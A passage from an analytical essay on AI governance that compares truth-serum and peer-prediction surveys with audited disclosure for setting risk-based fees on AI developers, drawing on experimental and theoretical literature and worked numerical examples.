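Both kinds of expert expect to score higher by being honest if everyone else is honest. The theory also assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, that people who give the same answer make the same predictions, and that the survey is large enough that one person's answer doesn't matter. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions, since even people who give the same answer make quite different predictions. They ran experiments to see whether the serum works anyway.

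A more serious problem for AI risk arises when a respondent's opinion tells it nothing about other people's opinions. Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in its own model and knows that no one else has heard of it. The discovery gives it no reason to think that other respondents are worried. If it knows that only 20% of them are, it expects to score −0.59 for answering honestly and 0.24 for answering falsely, so the serum rewards it for hiding the flaw.

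Other payment rules of this kind have similar trouble. The simplest, output agreement, pays two respondents if their answers match. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) proves that this rule can elicit what respondents know in common, and that no rule without verification can elicit private knowledge unless there are restrictions on how information is spread among respondents. The Bayesian Truth Serum relies on such a restriction, since it assumes that each person's opinion is a clue to everyone else's. That assumption is least likely to hold for knowledge that outsiders lack, which is mainly what the government would be asking developers for.

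### Agreement that reveals nothing

Output agreement also shows most clearly how a group can settle on useless answers. If everyone in the example answers "1% or less" whatever they believe, every pair matches and everyone earns the full payment, whereas only about 60% of pairs match when everyone answers honestly. An expert who believes otherwise and says so while the others answer "1% or less" never matches anyone, so she has no reason to be the first to answer honestly.

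The Bayesian Truth Serum removes the reward for joining the majority, but it still allows outcomes in which the answers reveal nothing. Suppose everyone tosses a coin to choose an answer and predicts a 50–50 split. Both answers then score ln(1), which is zero, and someone who answers honestly does no better. The experts in the table would score more for their answers if they were all honest. But when prediction scores count as much as answer scores, the payments cancel out across the group, so the group earns nothing extra for honesty.

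Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty typically isn't the outcome that pays respondents most under peer prediction. Theorists have since designed rules that pay honest groups more than groups that ignore their information. These rules usually need each respondent to answer several questions, so the agency can tell real agreement from agreement that would occur whatever the question.

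Even without coordination, a question about a probability may encourage dishonest answers, because the agency has to turn a number into a category. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, point out that the usual guarantees assume people hold one of a few opinions, but in practice people know something more detailed and then reduce it to a yes or no. They study respondents who say yes when their private figure passes a threshold.

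The agency wants that threshold to be 1%, but respondents might choose another. Suppose the agency pays for matching answers and most experts put the risk well below 1%. An expert whose estimate is 1.2% thinks most people will answer "1% or less", so she expects to earn more by saying the same. Her answer makes "1% or less" an even safer choice for someone whose estimate is 1.5%, and the process can continue until nobody answers "above 1%".

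### What people did in experiments

To test the serum, Weaver and Prelec asked people which items on a list they recognised, such as brands, historical figures and scientific terms. A third of the items did not exist, so any claim to recognise one of those was false. Prelec invented the serum, so he had an interest in the outcome.

In the first experiment, 133 people answered questions about 72 items. Some were told that the people with the top third of scores would each win $25 and that honest answers scored higher on average. The others had a one in three chance of winning $25 at random. Within each group, some people also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In the second experiment, some of the 117 students earned an amount for each answer that depended on its score, and the rest earned a flat 25 cents per item. All of them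 immediately saw what they had earned. The extra payment for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents.

| Payment | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Invented items "recognised", second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither incentive | 20% | 24% |
| Payment for exaggerating | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and payment for exaggerating | 14% | 16% |

The serum therefore almost cancelled the motive to exaggerate, and people still recognised about as many real items. But that motive was deliberately made weaker than the reward for honesty. In the first experiment, someone who claimed to know every item would have earned about $4.17 more than an honest respondent, while the chance of the $25 prize was worth $8.33. The experiment shows that the serum can outweigh a temptation smaller than its reward, but it is little guide to one worth hundreds of millions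 of dollars.

The answers from people paid only to exaggerate are more worrying. They didn't earn money for their scores, but Weaver and Prelec calculated the scores anyway. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored 0.23, while admitting ignorance scored only 0.08. Many people exaggerated but few expected others to, which made the false answer surprisingly common.

The same thing can happen in the experts example. Suppose that 60% of them are worried, but half of the worried ones answer "1% or less" to keep fees down, and nobody expects this. Only 30% then answer "above 1%", although the average prediction is about 43%. Worried experts who answer honestly score −0.35, and those who lie score 0.22. This is why Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers.

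In a third experiment, 27 people were paid according to the serum's scores, without being told how the scores worked or asked to be honest. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for people who had earned only the flat payment in the second experiment and 13% for people who had heard that honesty paid. The incentives worked partly by themselves, since people became less likely to claim invented items as the survey went on. Part of the serum's effect also seems to come from telling people that it works, but a developer's lawyers and economists would work out for themselves whether honesty paid.

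The serum couldn't correct mistakes that many people shared. In the second experiment, 43% of people paid under the serum claimed to recognise an invented film, *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, probably because they remembered the two real *Sister Act* films. Experts who all underestimate a risk for the same reason would likewise give sincere but wrong answers.

Total scores over 60 questions indicated fairly well which respondents were exaggerating (the correlation between a person's score and the share of invented items they claimed was −0.60). A survey on catastrophic risk would ask only a handful of questions, so a low score would be much weaker evidence about a particular developer.

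John, Loewenstein and Prelec anonymously surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, which people have reason to hide (*Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, 2012). Psychologists given an incentive for honesty admitted to more of these practices, and the effect was larger for practices they thought harder to defend. Their situation is closer to an AI developer's than that of people asked which brand names they recognise, but the psychologists were anonymous and an admission cost them no money.

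Peer prediction has done worse when the same people play repeatedly. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, in which several players played together over many rounds. Players coordinated on uninformative answers, while most players in games without peer prediction were consistently truthful. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm when answering honestly is about as easy as gaming the system.

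That experiment used a different rule from Prelec's serum, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Weaver and Prelec's participants also had little opportunity to coordinate, because each filled in one questionnaire and never met the others, whereas players in a repeated game can learn what the others usually do. A few large developers answering a yearly survey could learn this too, though the many independent experts in Trout's design would find it harder to coordinate.

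### What spot checks add

The elicitation literature describes a form of audit called a spot check, which compares a random share of answers with a trusted independent assessment. An agency could use spot checks alone or to make a truth serum more reliable.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares these two options. Its main example is a large university course in which students grade one another's essays and a teaching assistant can regrade a few. Under both options, a student whose grade the assistant checks earns a reward based on how closely the two grades agree. The other students get a reward based on their classmates' grades under one option and a flat reward under the other.

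A student grading an essay can read it carefully or, with no effort, glance at its length and formatting. Students who glance all see the same thing, so their grades agree more reliably than those of students who read. Gao and colleagues studied rules that reward respondents based only on their answers, work for groups of three or more, and don't need the designer to know in advance how opinions are distributed. They proved that for every such rule, there are situations in which all the students would earn more by glancing than by reading.

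Respondents to a survey of AI risk could take similar shortcuts. They could all repeat last year's published fee schedule, or base their answers on the size of the training run. Trout would bar them from polling experts shortly before the survey, but they would still know last year's result.

Under spot checks with a flat reward, a student has reason to read carefully if the assistant regrades enough essays. Suppose that reading an essay carefully takes effort worth $1 to the student. If the assistant regrades the essay, a careful grade earns $10 on average and a lazy one earns $4. Otherwise, both earn the same flat reward. If the assistant regrades each essay with probability p, careful reading raises the student's expected reward by $6p. This exceeds the $1 cost of effort when p is more than 1/(10 − 4), or about 16.7%. In general, the minimum rate of regrading is the cost of effort divided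 by the gap between the average rewards for careful and lazy grades.

Kaplow and Shavell's audit probability has the same form, since it is what a liar saves divided by what he would lose if audited. The calculation doesn't include other students' behaviour, so careful, honest grading is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each student whatever the others do. This guarantee is much stronger than a truth serum's, which applies only when the others are honest too.

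Now suppose that unchecked students earn $10 when their grade matches a classmate's, instead of a flat reward. Careful students agree 80% of the time, so they earn $8 on average, while students who all grade by length always agree and earn $10. The whole class is better off reading carefully than grading by length only if 10p + 8(1 − p) − 1 exceeds 4p + 10(1 − p), which requires the assistant to regrade more than 37.5% of the essays. If everyone else grades by length, a student who reads carefully might match them only half the time, and the assistant would have to regrade more than 54.5% of the essays to make her effort worthwhile. In this example, paying for agreement at least doubles the number of checks needed compared with a flat reward.

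Gao and colleagues proved more generally that if the shortcut is a stable outcome and pays everyone better than honesty when effort is free and nobody checks, adding peer prediction to spot checks never reduces the number of checks required. They showed that this condition holds for every peer prediction method they knew of that meets their two requirements, including output agreement and several rules that compare answers across many tasks.

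Prelec's original serum is not on the list, because Gao and colleagues think its guarantee requires an infinite number of respondents, though Weaver and Prelec say that honesty is the best policy on average even in very small groups. The theorem does cover later versions that other researchers designed for small groups, as long as they score predictions with a symmetric rule, meaning one that treats all possible answers alike. An agency surveying 100 experts could choose one of these versions, which have guarantees suited to a group that size but are covered by the theorem, or Prelec's original, which the theorem doesn't cover but which was designed for very large samples.

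*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) later showed how to reduce the checks under the simpler option by letting the checking rate depend on the grade a student reports. In one example, 80% of the assignments are good, students and assistants each judge an assignment correctly 90% of the time, and the reward for matching the assistant is worth 25 times as much to a student as avoiding the effort of grading. With a single checking rate, the assistant has to grade half of the assignments. If three students grade each assignment and the rate varies with the reported grade, she has to grade 18%.

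In their scheme a student earns money only if the assistant checks her grade and agrees with it, so checking a grade more often makes it more attractive to report. A lazy student would call every assignment good and usually be right, so the best scheme checks about 10% of the students who report a good assignment and 29% of those who report a bad one. Zarkoob and colleagues proved that, among schemes that make honesty a dominant strategy, the best one uses only the student's own report, so it does not check assignments more often when students disagree about them. Their proof covers only two possible grades, whereas a risk report could take any value.

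These results assume that someone can supply a trustworthy assessment. Gao and colleagues allow it to be imprecise as long as it isn't biased, but imprecision increases the amount of checking needed. If assistants' own grades varied so much that a careful report earned only $1.50 more than a lazy one, the teacher would have to check 66.7% of the essays, and if the gap were below $1, no amount of checking would be enough. An independent estimate of the probability of a catastrophe might be that imprecise, just as an audit of such an estimate might have a very low catch rate.

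### How much checking a peer method can replace

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a reply to this criticism from supporters of peer prediction. It measures a peer prediction method by the share of tasks an employer would have to check against the truth to get the same effort from its workers for the same money. A method with an equivalence of 0.5, for example, does as well as checking half of the tasks.

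One simulation had 50 workers label 500 items, with five workers on each item. Each worker chose an effort level between 0 and 1, and more effort produced more accurate labels. The employer ranked the workers by score and paid each one according to how many others he beat, so nobody could earn less than zero. Two of the peer methods did better than checking 60% of the items at getting workers to make an effort of 0.6. These were plain output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more when two workers agree on an unusual answer. Three other, more complicated methods did slightly worse than checking 50%.

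These results depend on workers already making some effort. When everyone is careless, each worker's answers are scored against noise, and the equivalence is low.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the reward for each task in advance, while Xu and colleagues let the employer choose a tournament that makes the most of the scores. Gao and colleagues also assume that every lazy student sees the same shortcut, so lazy students agree perfectly. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, a worker who makes no effort labels items at random and agrees with the others only by chance. Xu and colleagues add that the theorem's condition already implies an equivalence of zero for the peer method, so they don't find it surprising that such methods don't help.

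They still accept that the theorem may be a very strong criticism in practice, because shortcuts are common. For instance, people who rate a chatbot's answers can tell more easily whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. Xu and colleagues describe a later method by Kong and Schoenebeck that tries to use shortcuts by paying well-informed people to predict what less informed people will say. It assumes that the well-informed people also know what the others know, which is plausible for a developer that follows public debate about its own models.

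The reply has another limit that matters more for AI developers. Xu and colleagues assume that workers truthfully report what they see and vary only in how much effort they put into looking. They defend this assumption for simple payment rules, for which other researchers have proved that honesty is an equilibrium, but acknowledge that a tournament may give people a reason to misreport. For example, a worker might take risks with his answers to improve his chance of finishing near the top. Their simulation is good evidence that comparing answers can get people to work harder, but it doesn't test whether the comparison would lead someone to admit something that would harm them.

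### Respondents who gain by lying

Suppose that in the classroom example, a respondent who skips the work and gives the easy answer also gains $1 from outside the survey, for instance through a lower fee. The table shows how often the agency would have to check to make careful honesty the best choice for one respondent. As before, careful respondents match one another 80% of the time, and the easy answer matches a careful respondent's answer half the time.

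| Payment for an unchecked answer | Checks needed with no outside gain | Checks needed with an outside gain of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| $10 for a match, when the others are honest | 0 | 0 |
| $10 for a match, when the others give the easy answer | 54.5% | 63.6% |

Peer payments can therefore replace all checks if the outside gain is small (less than $2 in this example) and the respondent is confident that the others are honest. If she expects them to lie, the payments give her more reason to lie too. A flat reward with spot checks works equally well whatever she expects of the others. An agency that chose the serum would rely on respondents' beliefs about one another, which it can influence by choosing the respondents but can't observe.

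The payments would also have to be large. When the fee depends on the average of 100 answers, a developer saves $9 million by reporting a 1% risk as 0.1%. In the example of the worried expert, honesty scores 0.30 points more than a lie on average, so the agency would have to pay about $30 million a point to outweigh that saving. If the developer's own answer alone set its fee, the saving would be $900 million and the agency would have to pay about $3 billion a point. Honest respondents would also risk large losses. At $30 million a point, a worried developer that answered honestly would lose almost $18 million on its answer if only 20% of the others turned out to be worried.

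Xu and colleagues note that an employer who punishes bad work harshly enough needs to check very little of it, but they rule this out because ordinary workers can't be charged for their mistakes. A large AI developer can be charged, which gives spot checks an advantage here. If a false report cost the classroom respondent $60 more than an honest one instead of $6, the minimum checking rate would fall from 16.7% to 1.7%, or to 3.3% with the outside gain. The low fines in American law would remove most of this advantage, and so would a developer's inability to pay.

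Raising the stakes of a truth serum strengthens the incentive to lie for the developer that has found a flaw nobody else knows about. That developer expects the false answer to score 0.83 points more than the honest one. At $30 million a point, it would expect to earn about $25 million by keeping the flaw secret, on top of the $9 million it saves in fees.

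## Would audited disclosure do better than a truth serum for AI developers?

Trout preferred a truth serum to government inspection because he expected it to cost less, draw on more private information, protect developers' secrets and make developers more cooperative. Nobody appears to have tried either method on AI developers whose answers determine a fee, so a comparison has to rely on theory and on evidence from other fields.

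### The price of a survey and the price of an audit

A survey is cheaper to run than audits. If an agency paid 100 experts $10,000 each for a few days' work, the survey would cost $1 million a year. Auditing five developers thoroughly, at $5 million each, would cost $25 million.

The $24 million difference is small compared with the $900 million that a developer in the running example saves by lying. If audits made one such lie 3 percentage points less likely than a survey did, they would bring in an extra $27 million a year on average.

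The serum's payments would also expose the independent experts to large losses. At the $30 million a point needed to outweigh a developer's $9 million saving, the 60 experts who answered "1% or less" in the earlier example would each lose about $8.4 million. The agency would have to pay the experts on a much smaller scale than the developers and limit the losses. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies Prelec's serum to language models, notes that the score has no lower bound. Someone who predicts that nobody will give a particular answer loses an infinite number of points if anybody does.

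Trout is probably right that a survey would cost less, but the saving is too small to decide which method a government should use.

### Knowledge that only one company has

An engineer may suspect that a safeguard will fail and not write this down. Auditors who read only documents would miss her suspicion, but it could influence her company's answer to a survey. A survey can also collect the opinions of insurers, academics and officials who have no records to audit.

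Paying people according to others' answers can also encourage awkward admissions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Niklas Lehmann's review of more than 25 such payment rules, describes an experiment in which people bet on how others would answer. This method, called peer betting, increased the number of people who admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%.

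A developer's most valuable information is often something nobody else knows, and a truth serum can reward the developer for keeping it secret. Other scoring rules have the same weakness. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters into two groups and paying each forecaster for predicting the other group's median answer. They acknowledge that a forecaster would then have a reason to ignore information she thought the other group lacked. Their remedy is to use large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. That works when the information is in an obscure article, but not when it concerns a flaw in an unreleased model. If each outsider had a 0.1% chance of learning about the flaw, the chance that all 50 would miss it is about 95%.

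Lehmann also points out that these rules normally assume respondents don't care what happens to their answers. People who do care behave differently and need different incentives. He concludes that the rules can't yet be recommended for science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak.

Auditors can find a flaw in test results or logs even if no outsider knows about it, and they can interview engineers about their suspicions. Audits therefore seem better for getting the inside knowledge that the government most needs from developers, if someone has recorded it or is willing to talk. A survey is better for collecting opinions about public questions, such as how many terrorist groups would try to use a model.

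### What a number gives away

Trout's argument about secrets is stronger. A developer that answers a survey discloses only a number, but an auditor who reads its test results may learn which requests get past its safeguards, and each additional reader could leak them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share. They note that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. These precautions make leaks less likely, but a survey still exposes less confidential information.

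However, the survey can reveal a developer's answer if the agency calculates each developer's fee from the other developers' answers and publishes the fees. Suppose each fee depends on the average of the other 99 answers, and one developer answers 1% while everyone else answers 0.1%. The worried developer pays $100 million, and its rivals pay about $109 million each. A rival that knows its own answer and both fees can calculate that the worried developer answered 1%. It would learn that the developer saw a danger, but not what the danger was. The agency could prevent this by keeping the fees confidential or rounding them.

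The same safeguard makes it harder to reward an improvement that a developer keeps secret. If a developer halves its risk with a new safety technique, its own answer can't lower its fee. The fee falls only if the other respondents learn about the technique and believe it works, so the developer has to share its evidence or keep paying for the risk it has removed. Trout says the survey would show developers which risks they must reduce to lower their fees, but that requires respondents to know what each developer has done.

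### Cooperation and its limits

A developer that sees inspectors as opponents may try harder to hide things from them. Trout hopes that a survey would make the relationship more cooperative and the programme more legitimate, since developers would help to set the price.

Trout's survey would need investigators too. To punish collusion, officials would have to obtain developers' messages to one another or rely on whistleblowers. To keep the other respondents independent, they would have to check experts' shareholdings and consulting contracts. Trout would also ban private polls just before the survey, but researchers and forecasting websites regularly publish estimates of AI risk.

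Developers might also find a survey's result harder to accept than an audit's. A company can dispute an audit by responding to the evidence, and Brundage and colleagues would give it a formal chance to correct factual errors, but it can dispute a survey only by arguing that the other respondents are wrong. It may also not understand how the agency calculated its payment, because the payment rules are notoriously hard to follow. Most experiments have avoided this problem by telling people that honest answers earn the most. Lehmann warns that this may not be true, because it depends on other people being honest, and that people could stop trusting organisers who say it too often.

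It is unclear which method would be more cooperative. A survey requires less of developers at first, but an audit gives an honest developer a better way to prove its claims.

### What each method needs to work

Even if the agency leaves a developer's answer out of its own fee, the developer gains when its rivals understate their risks. If all five developers report 0.1% instead of 1% in a survey with 100 respondents, each saves about $36 million because of the other four answers. Trout expects an agreement to report low estimates to break down. But the same companies would answer every year, and if they could work out one another's answers from the fees, they could punish whoever broke the agreement. Developers would also share an interest in low estimates because high ones might lead to stricter rules for all of them.

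The large majority of independent experts in Trout's proposal limits what collusion can achieve, but it also dilutes inside knowledge. Audits avoid this trade-off, though they need independent auditors and large enough penalties.

| | Audited self-reporting | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| What the government collects | The developer's estimate and the evidence behind it | Each respondent's answer and prediction of others' answers |
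| Participants needed | One developer and a team of auditors | A large pool for Prelec's original rule; two or three for some later versions |
| Dependence on evidence | High, because auditors need records or witnesses | None for scoring, though respondents need evidence to form good opinions |
| Exposure of secrets | Auditors see confidential files | Low, unless the fees reveal individual answers |
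| Main way to cheat | Keep the real estimate out of the records | Agree on answers with others, or hide a flaw that nobody else knows about |
| Main cost | Skilled auditors, at perhaps $5 million a year per developer | Payments large enough to outweigh the gain from lying |

### Information that nobody can collect or check

Both methods require developers to report a number, but a useful one may not exist. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure rules for AI may require information that developers can't collect. They cite federal guidelines that ask developers to outline a project's potential impacts or risks, and doubt that developers can tell in advance which impacts are likely or how serious they will be. They think rules that rely too much on developers' predictions will produce unreliable reports. American securities law partly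 allows for this problem by protecting certain statements about the future that turn out to be wrong.

Even when developers can collect the information, officials may not check it. American food companies print nutritional information on their products, but the agencies responsible have stopped testing random samples. In 1994 Congress's auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. An AI authority could end up in the same position if its auditing budget shrank after a few years without incidents.

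Definitions can also leave gaps in disclosure. When a presidential order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, at most half of the agencies known to use it published a list. Customs and Border Protection did not count its facial scanning as AI. A developer could similarly leave an incident out of its report by deciding that it was not a "safeguard failure".

Guha and colleagues give good reasons not to base a premium on a developer's own probability estimate alone. A truth serum doesn't solve this problem, since it only asks more people to make the same difficult prediction. Their objection is weaker for test results and incident logs, which developers already collect and auditors can examine. Guha and colleagues also thought that no government agency was equipped to audit AI. Illinois has since turned to private auditors, but they may not be independent enough of the companies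 that pay them.

### Audit the facts and survey experts about what they mean

An authority could ask auditors to verify a developer's test results, security records and incident records, and then ask independent experts to estimate a probability from the verified facts. A flaw that only the developer had known about would be in the file each expert received, so an expert who took it seriously could expect the others to do the same. This would remove much of the reward for ignoring unusual information.

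The authority could pay the experts using reciprocal scoring, which rewards them for predicting other experts' answers. Karger and colleagues tested this method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast the answers to ten questions. People paid for predicting the answers of skilled forecasters were about as accurate as people paid according to the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people paid regardless of accuracy. But the first group had reason to think skilled forecasters would be close to the truth. Experts on AI risk might have less confidence in one another.

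A tournament on threats to humanity came closer to the real task. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that 169 people took part, including specialists in various risks and people with good records of forecasting everyday events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, for correctly forecasting smaller events on the way to a disaster and for guessing one another's answers. They couldn't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. The participants disagreed widely and changed their minds very little. The tournament shows that people will answer such questions under peer scoring, but not that developers would answer honestly, since no participant was a company whose fee depended on the result.

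The choice of panel would also matter because the experts disagree. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI and sceptics discussed their differences. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI were about 20 percentage points apart, and the discussions closed only about 1 point of the gap. An authority that chose mostly worried experts would charge much higher premiums than one that chose mostly sceptics, even if every expert was honest. The authority would need to publish how it chose the panel and include people with different views.

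The expert panel could also rank the improvements a developer might make, such as better monitoring or stricter access to a model, so that developers learn more than they would from a single probability. For this, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests scoring forecasters on how well they predict others' judgments about the value of different ways to reduce a risk.

This arrangement gives up some of the secrecy that makes the serum attractive, because experts would see a version of the evidence, but they wouldn't need all of it. For example, an expert could use the fact that safeguards blocked 92% of test requests without seeing the requests.

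### Using disagreement to decide where to look

If developers were audited more often when their estimates differed sharply from their peers' estimates, each would have to guess what the others would report. Zarkoob and colleagues considered a similar idea for teachers, who might want to check more grades if students all gave high marks to a very difficult assignment. But their best scheme, as described earlier, ignores other students' reports, so no student has to guess what the others will say.

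Comparing AI developers with one another would have a worse effect. If all five developers understated their risks equally, their reports would agree and trigger no extra audits. If one honestly reported 1% while the others reported 0.1%, the honest developer would stand out and draw the extra audits. The authority should instead compare each developer with the independent panel and look more closely only at those that report less risk than the panel does.

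Even then, a gap would not prove that a developer had lied, because informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It would justify reading more of the developer's files, but not imposing a penalty. An authority that audited all five developers every year could use the gaps to decide how closely to examine each one.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives a more general model in which the chance of an audit depends on what someone reports. The model assumes that the authority knows how common each type of person or firm is. A tax office can estimate that from millions of taxpayers, but an authority overseeing five developers would have to guess.

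### Forecasts recorded before anyone asks

A developer that expects an audit may write a convenient forecast just before it files its report. To prevent this, the authority could require the employees who estimate risk to submit their figures before major decisions, such as whether to release a model, in a sealed file that the developer can't alter. Auditors could then compare those figures with the developer's report and with what managers did.

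Employees might still give false figures because they know an auditor could read them. But the developer would have to persuade several people to lie in advance, and any of them might later tell the authority.

The sealed file could also include the quarterly forecasts of safeguard failures discussed earlier. The authority wouldn't have to check every forecast against the outcome, because honesty remains the best strategy as long as each forecast might be checked and the reward depends properly on the result. If it checked only one forecast in ten, it could keep the same incentive by making the payments ten times larger.

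Lehmann describes choice-matching, a way to connect such forecasts to questions that nobody can check. Each respondent answers an uncheckable question, such as whether the risk of catastrophe is above 1%, and makes a forecast that the authority can check. Her payment depends partly on the accuracy of her own forecast and partly on the accuracy of forecasts by people who gave the same answer to the uncheckable question. If she is worried, she should expect worried people to make better forecasts and therefore give the same answer as them.

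Choice-matching works only if respondents believe the two questions are closely connected. A study in Warsaw paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to plant trees. Only 54% of respondents thought that people who would pay more for the panels would also donate more, and 25% expected the opposite. Many experts might similarly doubt that minor safeguard failures are good evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Choice-matching also wouldn't remove a developer's much larger incentive to lower its premium.

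Someone other than the developer would have to decide what counted as a failure. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which proposes penalties for AI operators and has tested them only in simulations, acknowledges that an operator could defeat its scheme by controlling how outcomes are judged. It also identifies an unsolved problem with systems that change the conditions they operate in. A related problem is that a rule that rewarded accuracy alone could penalise developers for improving their models. A developer that predicted ten failures and then fixed the main weakness might have only two. The authority could avoid this by letting developers submit a new forecast whenever they made an important change.

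### The combined design in the running example

Suppose a developer privately believes that its yearly risk is 1%, so its honest premium is $1 billion. Auditors assigned and paid by the authority verify its test results and other facts. An independent panel then estimates a risk of 0.4%, because the facts don't reveal everything the developer knows. The developer pays a premium based on the panel's estimate or the average of its own staff's sealed forecasts, whichever is higher.

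The authority audits every developer each year and can make a liar pay up to $5 billion in total. Its auditors have a 15% chance of discovering that a developer has hidden its real estimate and a 50% chance of discovering falsified test results. If the two chances are independent, a developer that tells both lies has a 57.5% chance of being caught.

| What the developer does | Premium if the lie succeeds | Chance of exposure | Average cost |
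|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Not applicable | Not applicable | $1 billion |
| Reports 0.1% under audits alone | $100 million | 15% | $835 million |
| Hides its estimate under the combined design | $400 million | 15% | $1.09 billion |
| Hides its estimate and falsifies tests under the combined design | $100 million | 57.5% | $2.92 billion |

With audits alone, the developer saves money on average by lying. Adding the panel makes the same lie unprofitable, even though the auditors are no better at uncovering private beliefs. To get back to a $100 million premium, the developer would also have to falsify facts, which are easier to check. If auditing five developers cost $25 million and paying the panel cost another $1 million, the total would be 1.3% of the $2 billion that the developers would owe at the panel's 0.4%.

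These results depend on the size of the penalty. If the developer had to repay only the missing premium and a $3 million fine, hiding its estimate would cost about $490 million on average, much less than reporting it honestly.

They also depend on the auditors. If a developer could choose lenient ones, the chance of discovering a hidden estimate might fall to the 12% that auditors achieved under Gujarat's old rules. Lying would then cost $952 million on average and would be profitable again, despite the panel.

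The panel would also fail to help if the developer's worry came from a flaw that none of the facts revealed. Suppose the panel estimated a risk of 0.1% and the auditors still had a 15% chance of finding the developer's real estimate. Lying would then cost $835 million, the same as without a panel. To make honesty cheaper than lying, the authority would have to raise the chance of exposing the hidden estimate above 18.4%, for example by protecting and rewarding employees who revealed it.
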